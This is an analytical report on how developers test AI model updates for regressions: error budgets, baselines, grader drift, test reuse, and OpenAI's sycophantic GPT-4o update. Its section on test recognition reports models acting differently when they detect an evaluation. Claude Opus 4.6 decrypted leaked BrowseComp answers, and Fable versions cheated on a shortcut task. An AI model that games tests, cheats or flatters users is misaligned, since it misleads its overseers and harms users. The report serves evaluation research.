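In the worked example, dividing a total error rate of 20% evenly among fifteen updates gives each test an error rate of about 1.3% instead of 5%. The first update's chance of passing then falls from 93% to 81%, and restoring it to 93% takes about 14,000 prompts per version instead of 10,000.

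The budget also delays good updates. In another simulation, every proposal was four points better than the current version. All the policies that allowed updates finished near 80% sensitivity, but the average over the twenty rounds was 75.3% for BAC and 75.7% for BABR, compared with 77.1% for Reset and 79.0% for approving everything. The study's text reports a 4% gap between the final BABR and Reset models, but its table shows none. BAC and BABR therefore only delayed the improvement, though a delay could still matter a lot if the update fixed a dangerous fault. None of the simulated policies could go back to an older version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. A developer that can withdraw a bad update quickly can reasonably approve updates a little faster.

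How strict a budget is depends on how often the model changes. At one update every six weeks, fifteen updates take about 21 months. Cursor's Composer could go through fifteen in about three days, so the same budget would allow about 23 bad approvals a year. Limiting them to one a year would mean testing each version at an error rate of about 0.06%. Keeping the 93% pass rate would then require about 23,000 prompts per version, or roughly 40 million answers a year. A company that already collects billions of tokens for each update could probably manage this if automated judges could grade the answers reliably.

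A developer that trains several candidates and releases whichever one passes needs an error budget too. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly beyond the tolerance. Testing each at the usual error rate led to the release of a harmful one in 97.5% of trials, while dividing the error rate among the candidates cut this to 3.0%. The calculation does not account for the separate problem of test questions becoming less useful through repeated use.

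Feng and colleagues concede that no automatic policy can control errors indefinitely without giving up a lot of improvement. They suggest that experts do a comprehensive review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between. That interval seems too long for a chatbot that gets a new snapshot every six weeks.

### Objections to a fixed baseline

One objection to a fixed baseline is that it becomes irrelevant as models improve. Few people would be reassured to hear that a 2026 model is no less safe than one from 2023. The alternating simulation supports this objection, but the developer can replace the baseline only when a full evaluation has shown a newer version to be better, much as BABR does with its benchmarks. Replacing it on a fixed date each year would be a slower form of bio-creep, since a two-point margin would allow a loss of ten points in five years.

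Some harms need an absolute limit as well. An old model may have been safe only because it was too weak to help with a cyberattack, and a much stronger model that refuses just as often would not be as safe. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a framework for deployed language systems, caps the probability of each severe failure directly. Neither gains elsewhere nor a favourable comparison with an older version can compensate for breaching a cap.

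Intended changes in policy can also look like regressions. Suppose a developer wants its model to discuss violence in fiction more freely. The new version will score worse under the old grading rules even if it does what the developer wants. The developer could grade both versions' answers under the new rules, and report scores separately for the prompts on which the policy didn't change. If the score on those prompts also fell, the new policy can't be the cause of that drop. The developer should write down the policy change before running the test, or it could explain away any bad result as intended.

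A third difficulty is that users ask for different things over time. *The ABC of non-inferiority margin setting* (Julious, 2011) lists *constancy* among the conditions a drug trial relies on, meaning that the older drug has the same effect now as in the trial that established it. A fixed baseline relies on a similar condition, because a version that refused 95% of harmful requests in 2024 may refuse far fewer of the requests people send in 2026. Running both versions on current requests would largely solve this problem, and the old prompts would still show whether earlier behaviour had changed. Abbas and colleagues recommend testing each update on both a persistent set and a fresh one.

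### When conditions keep changing

Even policies with an error budget can leave a model worse than the original when conditions change. In their last simulation, Feng and colleagues let the ranking of versions change over time, so a bad update could look good when tested. BAC finished with a sensitivity of 63%, while keeping the original would have given 77%.

In a follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, Jean Feng (2020) simulated four fixed policies under four patterns of change and found that their ranking differed between patterns. Repeated testing worked well when the data were stable but badly when the data shifted after each approval, while a more defensive policy did the reverse.

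Never updating a model was also risky. On intensive-care records covering about ten years, the average loss of a model predicting deaths in hospital rose from 0.08 to 0.10 without retraining. On Yelp reviews from 2008 to 2018, a locked model's error in predicting star ratings rose from 0.85 to 1.15 stars. Approving every update did best on the hospital data, although Feng considers that too risky in practice. Repeated testing did best on the reviews.

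The proposed solution runs several policies at once and gives more weight to those that have recently done well. The system can also abstain, for example by referring a patient to a doctor, for a fixed penalty. The version that searched over twelve policies did at least as well as the best of the four fixed policies in every simulation, and nearly as well as the best one on the real data.

This method would be hard to apply to a chatbot. It needs correct labels for a representative sample of recent cases, and it tracks only one measure of performance. It limits the average loss over time, but one bad version could still cause a disaster. A chatbot could abstain by refusing or by passing the request to an older version, but refusing too often is a fault that the developer needs to measure. The warning that an old version can get worse at its job without changing still applies, so the developer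 has to keep testing the baseline too.

### Which answers changed

All these policies compare average scores, which can stay almost the same even when many individual answers change. A *negative flip* is a question that the old version answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. The score changes by the share of questions the update fixed minus the share it broke. A one-point fall on 10,000 questions could mean 150 new failures and 50 fixes, or 1,100 new failures and 1,000 fixes.

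Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted the questions that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right in five updates to small open models. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, accuracy on 3,000 multiple-choice questions fell by 0.6 points. But Llama 3.1 missed 277 (29.1%) of the 951 questions that Llama 3 had answered correctly, and correctly answered about 260 that Llama 3 had missed. Across the five updates and six tests, the share of previously correct answers that became wrong ranged from 2.6% to 55.2%, and the largest loss came with a 1.8-point rise in accuracy.

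Those figures probably overstate how much the models changed. On the multiple-choice test, the models answered without reasoning first, and Llama 3 was right less than a third of the time, so some of its correct answers were surely lucky guesses. To separate real changes from noise, Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked each version every question ten times. Between the same two Llama versions, accuracy on 2,000 questions rose by 1.6 points. Llama 3.1 did reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. It tended to do worse in physics and better in law, economics and psychology.

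Asking each question once was a poor way to find the real changes. It missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed, and 83 of the 329 that appeared to flip had not reliably changed. Cacioli estimates that three answers per question would give reasonably reliable results, so few extra answers are needed.

Both studies measured knowledge and skill, not safety, but refusals can flip in the same way. A developer could cap the negative flip rate as well as the fall in the average. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) reports that some researchers already train new models under such a cap, set at zero or a small constant. For requests about biological weapons, a developer might want staff to read every prompt that the old version refused and the new one answered.

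Abbas and colleagues define a broader measure for outcomes such as answering, abstaining or referring the request to a person. If g(x) is the outcome a version chooses for request x, then

D = P(g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x))

A value above zero isn't in itself a failure, because some of the changes may be improvements or intended policy changes. The developer can use the measure to find which requests to inspect. It misses cases where both versions answer but the new answer is more dangerous, so somebody still has to grade the answers.

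## Keeping the test itself constant

Comparing two versions of a model only works if both take the same test under the same conditions. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) points out that when a developer claims a model is safer than its predecessor, the claim means that the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built. That score can change because the model changed or because the test did, and a test can change even if its questions stay the same.

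### Using the same questions again and again

A developer that never trains on its test questions can still fit a model to them. Suppose it tries twenty versions of a safety update and keeps the one that scores best on a set of 1,000 prompts. It then makes twenty variations of that version and tests those on the same prompts. The versions it keeps do well on these prompts partly because they are safer and partly by luck. The luck won't carry over to other prompts, so after enough rounds the score is higher than the model would get on new ones.

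The size of the error depends on whether the developer looks at earlier scores before deciding what to test next. If it fixes k versions in advance and tests each on n questions, the largest error among the k scores grows roughly as

√(log k / n)

If every new version can depend on the earlier scores, the error can grow as fast as

√(k / n)

If 1,000 programs answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions at random, each has a true accuracy of 50%, and the best will score about 55% by luck. But someone who sees all the scores can reverse the answers of each program that scored below 50%, then take a majority vote on every question. The vote would get about 79% of these questions right, but only 50% of new ones.

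*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a similar trick for climbing the leaderboards of machine-learning competitions. A developer has no reason to attack its own test, so the real inflation in scores is probably much smaller. Still, a team that updates its model every six weeks and compares thirty candidates each time would use the same questions about 260 times a year.

Statisticians have devised ways to reuse a test more safely. They call the test data a "holdout" because the developer withholds it from training. It has nothing to do with a long-term holdout, which is a group of users. In *The Reusable Holdout*, Dwork and colleagues (2015) put a program between the developer and the withheld data:

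1. The developer measures a version on data it can look at freely, then asks for the score on the withheld data.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, the program repeats the score from the open data. The developer learns almost nothing about the withheld questions.
3. If they differ by more, the program returns the withheld score with some random noise added, and deducts the request from a budget.
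4. When the budget runs out, the developer needs new questions.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler. It reports a new score only if that score beats the best one so far by a set amount, and otherwise repeats the old best. People therefore can't learn from tiny differences, and the error grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. But a safety team mainly wants to know when scores drop, which the Ladder hides. A similar method for safety could presumably return only "pass" or "fail" against the agreed margin, which would reveal little as long as most updates passed.

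Fresh questions avoid the problem altogether. Feng and colleagues test every proposed update to medical software on newly collected patient data. They note that the reuse methods can't evaluate an update that relies on a measurement nobody had taken before. A chatbot developer can write new prompts fairly easily, but the new set may be easier or harder than the old one, so the frozen reference has to answer it too.

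Public tests can also get easier when their answers leak. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that BrowseComp answers have spread through academic papers, blog posts and GitHub discussions, where a model can find them during the test. In some cases Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted its answers. A later model could score higher only because more of the answers are online. If an old snapshot also scores higher than when it was first tested, leaked answers are a likely explanation.

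### When the grader changes

Developers often use one AI model to grade another's answers. If they replace the grader, new scores are no longer directly comparable with old ones. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured how much the scores shift by having successive models grade the same 977 Brazilian exam essays, each marked out of 1,000.

| Old grader | New grader | Change in average score |
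|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The essays didn't change, so the differences must come from the graders or the way Amazon hosted them. Newer graders weren't consistently stricter. Correlation with human scores, a common check, would have been little help, because it was between 0.47 and 0.56 for all twelve graders in the study. A grader can rank essays reasonably well while marking all of them too low.

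To separate a change in the model from a change in the grader, the developer can store the old version's answers and grade both sets with both graders. Here is an invented example:

| Answers | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Old version (stored) | 94% safe | 90% safe |
| New version | 95% safe | 91% safe |

The new version is one point better, but the new grader is four points stricter, so a developer that compared the original 94% with the latest 91% would wrongly conclude that safety had fallen by three points. If the two graders disagreed about which version was safer, people would have to read a sample of the answers.

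The developer has to do this while the old grader is still available. In Sunkavalli's study, Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable after grading the Portuguese essays but before grading the English ones.

Subtracting the four points would not always be enough. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 scored them about a third of a standard deviation higher than Qwen 3.5, which a developer can largely correct by adjusting the scale. But Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, even though it still described each one's flaws in specific terms. Of the proposals it selected as the top 30%, 59% differed from version 3.1's selection.

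Zhang and Yang recommend against using a new grader whose scores no longer show the differences between answers, because no adjustment can recover them. If a new grader ranks answers in a different order, a conversion formula won't work, and the developer has to regrade the old answers. Zhang and Yang suggest about 200 trial gradings to find out which problem a new grader has. The trial should use the same kind of material as the real test, because a grader's performance can depend on the material. Mistral-Small 3.2, for example, could still tell good work from bad when it reviewed code.

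Comparing two graders doesn't show which one is right, so people have to label some answers themselves. Li uses a fixed set of human-labelled answers to work out whether the product or the grader has changed. The current grader keeps regrading this set alongside the product's new answers. An update to the product can't affect the stored answers, so if their grades change, the grader has changed. When Li switched the grader from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method correctly identified a grader change in all 60 runs.

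A stricter grading prompt was harder to diagnose because it also lowered the product's scores. The method was right in 110 of 120 runs. If the grader rechecks the fixed answers too rarely, the product's alarm can go off first, and a team might withdraw a model that has nothing wrong with it.

The fixed set can be small if the shift is large. In Sunkavalli's study, regrading 20 essays would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift between the two Opus versions took about 100 essays. That shift is only 1.9% of the scale, but it would use up nearly all of a margin of two percentage points.

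Calibrating the new grader on 100 human-marked essays removed almost all of the false 133-point drop on average, but Nova Lite still put 26% of essays on the wrong side of a pass mark. Similarly, a safety test that labels each answer safe or unsafe can be correct on average and still get many labels wrong.

### Replacing a test that has become too easy

When good models all score near the maximum, a test can no longer distinguish between them. Two Qwen models scored 94.8% and 94.9% on MaScQA, an older materials-science test, but their scores differed by 18.7 points on a newer benchmark, *FrontierMat* (2026). A developer that kept using the old test could miss a large improvement or decline.

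Mistakes in the test also matter more near the top of the scale. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts regraded models' answers on six physics benchmarks and found flaws in all six, such as incorrect reference solutions and ambiguous questions. Benchmark errors accounted for 63% of the error cases they audited. If 3% of the questions on a safety test have the wrong expected answer, a perfect model would score 97%, and a model that scored 98% must be giving some of those wrong answers. Correcting the answer key changes the test, so the developer should regrade the older versions' stored answers with the new key.

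When exam boards replace a test, they include some of the old questions in the new one. AI developers can do this too, and they can also give both tests to the frozen reference, a model that stays the same even if the tests are years apart. Exam boards can't do the equivalent because human candidates learn between tests.

Suppose the reference refuses 97% of harmful requests on the old test and 78% on a harder new one. An updated model refuses 83% on the new test. Adding the 19-point difference would give it 102% on the old test, which is impossible, so it is better to work with odds (the share refused divided by the share answered):

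model's odds on old test = model's odds on new test × (reference's odds on old test / reference's odds on new test)

The reference's odds are 97/3, or about 32.3, on the old test and 78/22, or about 3.55, on the new one. The updated model's odds on the new test are 83/17, or about 4.88. Its estimated odds on the old test are therefore 4.88 × 32.3 / 3.55, or about 44.5, which corresponds to a score of 97.8%. Its five-point gain over the reference on the new test would have been less than one point on the old one.

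This calculation assumes that the new test is harder by the same factor for every model, which the shared questions help to check. Suppose both tests include the same 400 questions, and the reference model originally scored 88% on them. If it now scores 83%, something other than the questions has probably changed, such as the grader or the hosting. If it still scores 88%, the conversion predicts that the updated model will score about 91% on them. If the updated model scored 80% instead, it would have improved on the new questions and got worse on the old ones, so no single conversion could describe both.

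### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is in a test. If the *test effect* is a version's score in testing minus the score it would get in ordinary use, then

measured change = change in ordinary use + change in the test effect

System cards give good reason to doubt that the test effect is the same for every version, so it may not cancel out when versions are compared. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced awareness of being in an evaluation significantly more often than earlier models did.

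However, a model's comments about tests are an imperfect measure. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more such comments than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed this mainly to more refusals and a change in how the model worded them. A model can also recognise a test without saying so, as Anthropic found with Claude Mythos 5.

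Anthropic therefore examines the model's internal activity as well. According to the results quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that influence a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much these choices changed or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how much of the difference between Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 on a safety test comes from the models recognizing the test.

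A small experiment shows how much it could matter. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two versions of Claude Fable a task with a tempting shortcut, and in some runs added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Version | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

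Fable 5.2 cheated less in both cases, by 23 points without the line and 46 points with it, so the size of the improvement depended heavily on how much the task looked like a test. These results come from one task studied over a couple of days, and peralice calls them very tentative.

Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated had no significant effect. But telling it the test's correct purpose shifted its score substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose shifted the score in the opposite direction. A new version might therefore score lower just because it wrongly guesses what the testers want.

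Sometimes a developer gives up on a test for this reason. In a passage of the Claude Haiku 4.5 system card quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic declined to publish full results from a set of extreme scenarios involving blackmail, murder and false accusations. Haiku 4.5 had often identified the scenarios as tests in its responses, and Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent real behaviour. That was probably the right decision, but it left a gap in the series of results across model versions. More realistic scenarios would start a new series, and comparisons with older versions would require running the new test on them too.

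A developer could also run each version with and without a line like peralice's, and report both scores. This measures how sensitive a version is to an explicit cue, though the line might not affect a model that had already recognised the test. Comparing test results with real use is more direct, and OpenAI is starting to track the difference between the two.

### One try or several

Most scores in this report so far come from counting correct answers, without requiring a model to get the same question right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency with 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. The top five of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and variants.

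Much of this drop follows from simple arithmetic. If a model has a 97% chance of answering correctly each time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets four answers in a row right with a probability of

0.97⁴ ≈ 0.885

Another model could also score 97% on a single try by always failing the same 3% of questions, and it would score 97% for consistency too. An update could turn one kind of model into the other without changing the single-try score.

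This difference matters a lot for safety. Suppose both models refuse 97% of harmful requests. Repeating a request gains a user nothing if the model always fails on the same requests, but if it fails at random, a user who sends the same request 20 times has a 46% chance of getting at least one harmful answer (1 − 0.97²⁰). The exam tests basic skills, so its figures don't measure how consistently models refuse. A developer could measure that by sending each harmful request several times, using the same number of tries and the same temperature for every version.

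Kelly and colleagues released only about 20% of the prompts, which should slow leaks. But the way they chose the questions makes some comparisons between versions unfair. In May and June 2026 they tested questions on five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and kept only the questions that at least one model got wrong at least once in four tries. Some of those errors were bad luck, and rerunning the five models would remove their effect. The questions would still target those five models' weaknesses, though, so a later model could score higher just by having different weaknesses. OpenAI's gore prompts, which also target earlier models' failures, have a similar bias.

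## Deciding what counts as a better model

An update usually raises some scores and lowers others, so even a developer with perfectly consistent tests has to decide which changes matter more. Companies that run A/B tests decide this with an overall evaluation criterion (OEC). According to Kohavi and colleagues, the OEC can be a single metric, a weighted combination of several, or a scorecard that lists them separately. Kohavi and Longbotham want a single measure, because experiments very often improve one important metric and hurt another, and staff need an agreed way to trade them off.

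The company should choose the overall evaluation criterion (OEC) before it sees any results. Kohavi and Longbotham recommend computing hundreds of metrics for each experiment, since they can reveal surprises, but some will improve by luck. If a change has no effect and a team looks at 20 independent metrics, there is a 40% chance that at least one shows a statistically significant improvement. A team that picks its OEC after seeing the results can therefore often find a reason to ship the change.

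Finding a good measure is harder than agreeing on one early. The measure has to show a change within about two weeks and predict progress toward the company's long-term goals. Profit is a poor choice because a company can increase it for a while just by raising prices.

### The Bing bug

During a Microsoft experiment on its search engine, Bing, a bug gave users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user rose by more than 30%. The executives' main long-term goals for Bing included its share of all search queries and its revenue per search, so by those measures the bug was a large improvement.

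Kohavi and colleagues explain that people who didn't find what they wanted had to search again. They also clicked on more ads, because the ads were now more useful relative to the results. Over time, these users would have moved to a competitor.

To find a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues broke the number of queries in a month into three factors:

queries = users × (sessions per user) × (distinct queries per session)

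A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. An experiment can't measure the effect on the number of users, because the company decides how many people go into each group. Queries per session is ambiguous, since a fall could mean that people found their answers faster or that they gave up. Sessions per user is more useful because satisfied people come back more often, and it became a key part of Bing's overall evaluation criterion (OEC).

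In an invented example, users normally have 10 sessions a month with 2 queries each, for a total of 20 queries. A bug raises queries per session to 2.3 and lowers sessions to 9.7. Total queries rise 12% to 22.3, although users come back 3% less often.

Kohavi and Longbotham note that detecting a given percentage change in sessions per user takes more users than it does for some other metrics, and that running the experiment for longer doesn't add statistical power. This gives teams a reason to use more sensitive measures instead, such as clicks or ratings.

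### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published a detailed account of how this happened.

OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed the use of memory and fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

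The review before launch had four main parts:

1. Staff ran offline tests, which use stored prompts, to measure things like maths, coding, chat quality and personality.
2. Expert testers talked to the model to see whether it felt right. OpenAI calls these "vibe checks".
3. Safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers on high-stakes topics such as suicide and health.
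4. A small number of users got the new model in an A/B test.

The offline results generally looked good, and the A/B test suggested users liked the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance. The company therefore had to weigh good test results against a vague warning from experienced testers, and it relied on the results, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

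OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night staff changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI had made many candidate versions and A/B tested the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. Users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user.

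The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI writes that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, but three employees say the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI's managers overruled a fairly precise objection.

HH would have done well on a measure much like the one Microsoft chose for Bing. People return to a search engine mostly because it finds things, but they may return to a chatbot because it praises them. A spokesperson for OpenAI told the *Times* that the company looks at return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. This is surely true of most people, but when OpenAI and MIT studied ChatGPT users, those with the worst mental and social outcomes were on average the heaviest users. Heavy use may not have caused their problems, since lonely people may use a chatbot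 more. Either way, return visits are an ambiguous measure for a chatbot, just as queries per session are for a search engine.

Restoring the previous version didn't fully solve the problem either. That version, GG, dated from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have been worse at maths, science and coding. Comparing HH with GG would have understated how far the model had drifted, which is the usual weakness of a rolling baseline.

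In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account, it promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process and give more weight to expert testers. It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. In some cases, volunteers would try a model before release. OpenAI also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

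### OpenAI's launch process in 2026

OpenAI acted on some of these promises within months. Its system card for GPT-5, released in August 2025, reports an offline sycophancy test and early A/B tests. In the A/B tests, sycophantic answers were less common than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. In October 2025, OpenAI created tests for emotional reliance and mental health. But its system cards for GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026 and for the updated GPT-5.6 models in August have no section on sycophancy, though the company may still test for it internally.

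OpenAI's published process for everyday chat models now starts with offline tests on difficult prompts. The company checks which changes from the previous model are statistically significant, and simulates long conversations about self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance. It then tries the model with real users, looks for an increase in undesirable answers, and continues monitoring after launch.

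In August 2026 the offline and online results disagreed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for that month's release, contains these scores, where higher is safer:

| Version | Gore | Self-harm, simulated conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 81.2% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, original | 60.4% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 79.7% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 82.7% | 96.7% |
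| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 76.5% | 90.1% |

The share of messages that broke the self-harm policy in simulated conversations rose from 3.3% for the June update to 9.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI called this a statistically significant regression but released the model, noting that it had seen no increase in undesirable answers about self-harm during online experiments. It said it would investigate why the results differed.

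That decision is defensible. The simulated users are adversarial and the conversations are deliberately hard, so a lower score on them may affect few real people. The new score was also higher than that of any version before June. Unlike in April 2025, the online experiment measured the harm in question as well as whether people liked the model. But OpenAI doesn't report how many users took part or how small an increase in harm the experiment could have detected, so its result is weak evidence.

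The table also shows how well OpenAI has kept its promise to explain updates. Its release note for the May update lists no known limitations, and the safety scores appeared only in August. The gore score had risen by 19 points, so the figure OpenAI published at launch was probably out of date within about three weeks. The undisclosed change was an improvement, but users had no way of knowing that.

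OpenAI has a stricter process for its most capable models. GPT-6 Astra had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely. A Safety Advisory Group also makes recommendations about severe risks, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

### A weight, a limit or a veto

A developer can include safety in the decision by giving it a weight in one overall score, setting a limit on how far safety may fall, or letting someone block the release.

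With a weight, the score might be

score = (extra satisfied conversations) − w × (extra harmful conversations)

where w is the number of satisfied conversations that would make up for one harmful one. This forces the developer to state its trade-offs openly. It also counts the cost of excessive caution, since a model that refuses everything harms nobody and helps nobody. For ordinary qualities, such as speed against thoroughness, a weighted score is probably the best approach. OpenAI already makes that trade-off when it shortens a model's thinking time because users prefer faster answers.

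A weighted score works badly for serious harms. Suppose each satisfied conversation adds one point, each severe harm subtracts w points, and w is 10,000. An update that satisfies users in 20,000 more conversations per million but causes one extra severe harm passes easily, and many people would find that unacceptable. A higher w would block the update, but the developer would then have to measure the harm very precisely. If severe harms occur 10 times per million conversations under both versions, and each group has a million conversations, the groups will typically differ by four or five cases by chance alone. Even at 10,000 points per harm, that difference changes the score by about 45,000 points, more than twice the 20,000 points gained from satisfied users.

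Weights can also shift by accident. OpenAI's training reward was a weighted combination of signals, and adding new ones reduced the influence of the one that restrained sycophancy. The same could happen to a launch score if a team kept adding measures of user satisfaction.

A *guardrail metric* is one that must not worsen beyond a set limit, however much the OEC improves. Microsoft tested adding extra links to Bing's ads, aiming to raise revenue without worsening measures of user engagement. Kohavi and Longbotham report that the links raised revenue, but pages loaded more slowly and the engagement measures got worse. The team compensated by showing fewer ads per query. The final design had no net effect on users and still earned tens of millions of dollars a year. Under a weighted score, the first design might have passed, because the extra revenue could have outweighed the harm to users.

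Guardrails can be automatic, so they work even when a company updates its product daily. One worked after release when OpenAI withdrew an o4-mini update after a rise in content flags. The main weakness of guardrails is that somebody has to think of the metric first. A limit on sycophancy would probably have stopped HH, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy to which it could apply a limit.

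Adding guardrails helps with that but causes more false alarms. With 20 independent guardrails that each have a 5% false-alarm rate, a harmless update has a 64% chance of setting off at least one. As with offline tests, a non-inferiority test is a better rule for important harms, if the company can collect enough data.

The third option is a veto that lets expert testers block an update even when all the metrics look good. The strongest argument for it is that testers noticed something wrong with HH that did not show up in the offline tests or the A/B test. People can notice a new kind of problem before anyone has built a test for it.

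On the other hand, expert judgement is subjective and hard to check, and testers may disagree. A company that blocked every update that felt "slightly off" might release very little. We also don't know how often OpenAI's testers have been uneasy about updates that turned out fine. More generally, Kohavi and Longbotham argue that people are bad at judging ideas, since only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the metric they were meant to improve. However, that statistic is about predicting whether a feature will benefit users. OpenAI's testers were describing behaviour they had already seen, which is much easier.

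A veto could be temporary. A tester who objected would have to describe the problem and give examples, and the company would delay the launch until it had built a quick test for it. For HH, a few hundred graded answers might have been enough. In a hypothetical case where the share of sycophantic answers doubled from 5% to 10%, about 430 answers from each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The sycophancy was evidently common enough for users to notice within days, so OpenAI could have measured it without a huge sample.

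The three methods suit different problems, and a developer can combine them. I expect weights to work for ordinary qualities, guardrails for harms that are common enough to measure, and a veto for severe risks and for problems that have no metric yet. Whoever holds the veto should not also be responsible for growth. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT sent staff a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A manager with that target would find it hard to reject a version that brought people back more often.

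### Harms too rare for an A/B test

An A/B test can miss a rare harm even if the developer measures exactly the right thing. Suppose a company checks 100,000 conversations with a new model and finds no cases of some severe harm. The highest rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is the p that solves

(1 − p)^100,000 = 0.05

which is about 3 in 100,000. A service with 10 million conversations a day could therefore still have up to 300 cases a day. In general, finding no cases in n conversations leaves room for a rate of about 3/n.

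Showing that a new version is worse than the old one takes even more data. If a rare harm currently occurs at rate p, the usual sample-size formula gives roughly 23.5/p conversations with each version for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate.

| Current rate | Conversations needed per group |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 23,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.4 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 235 million |

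These figures assume that the company classifies every conversation correctly. If an AI grader wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,000, a real rise from 1 to 2 cases in 100,000 would look like a rise from about 101 to 102 flags in 100,000, and detecting it would take about 160 million conversations per group. Having people review the flagged conversations would largely fix this. In a test with 2.4 million conversations per group, they would have to read about 2,400 from each group, which is a lot of work but feasible.

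The figures also depend on conversations being independent. But a person in crisis may have dozens of conversations with the same model, so a few people could account for most of the cases. Counting affected users is safer, but the company then needs millions of users per group.

Some serious problems are common enough for an A/B test to detect a large change. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries translate into 560,000 people. Detecting a doubling of that rate would take only about 34,000 users per group. But detecting a 10% increase would take about 2.4 million, and at ChatGPT's scale a 10% increase would be 56,000 more people. (The estimate doesn't show that the chatbot caused their symptoms.)

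A two-week experiment also can't measure harm that takes months to develop, such as growing dependence on a chatbot. Testing one update at a time can miss the combined effect of many updates.

### What to test before users are involved

Developers usually use offline tests and experiments for different purposes. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* describes the company's approach. Offline tests, in which AI judges rate qualities such as relevance and tone, *verify* that a change does what its designers intended. Experiments then *validate* that real users respond as the company hoped. Spotify runs the offline tests first to keep weak candidates from reaching users.

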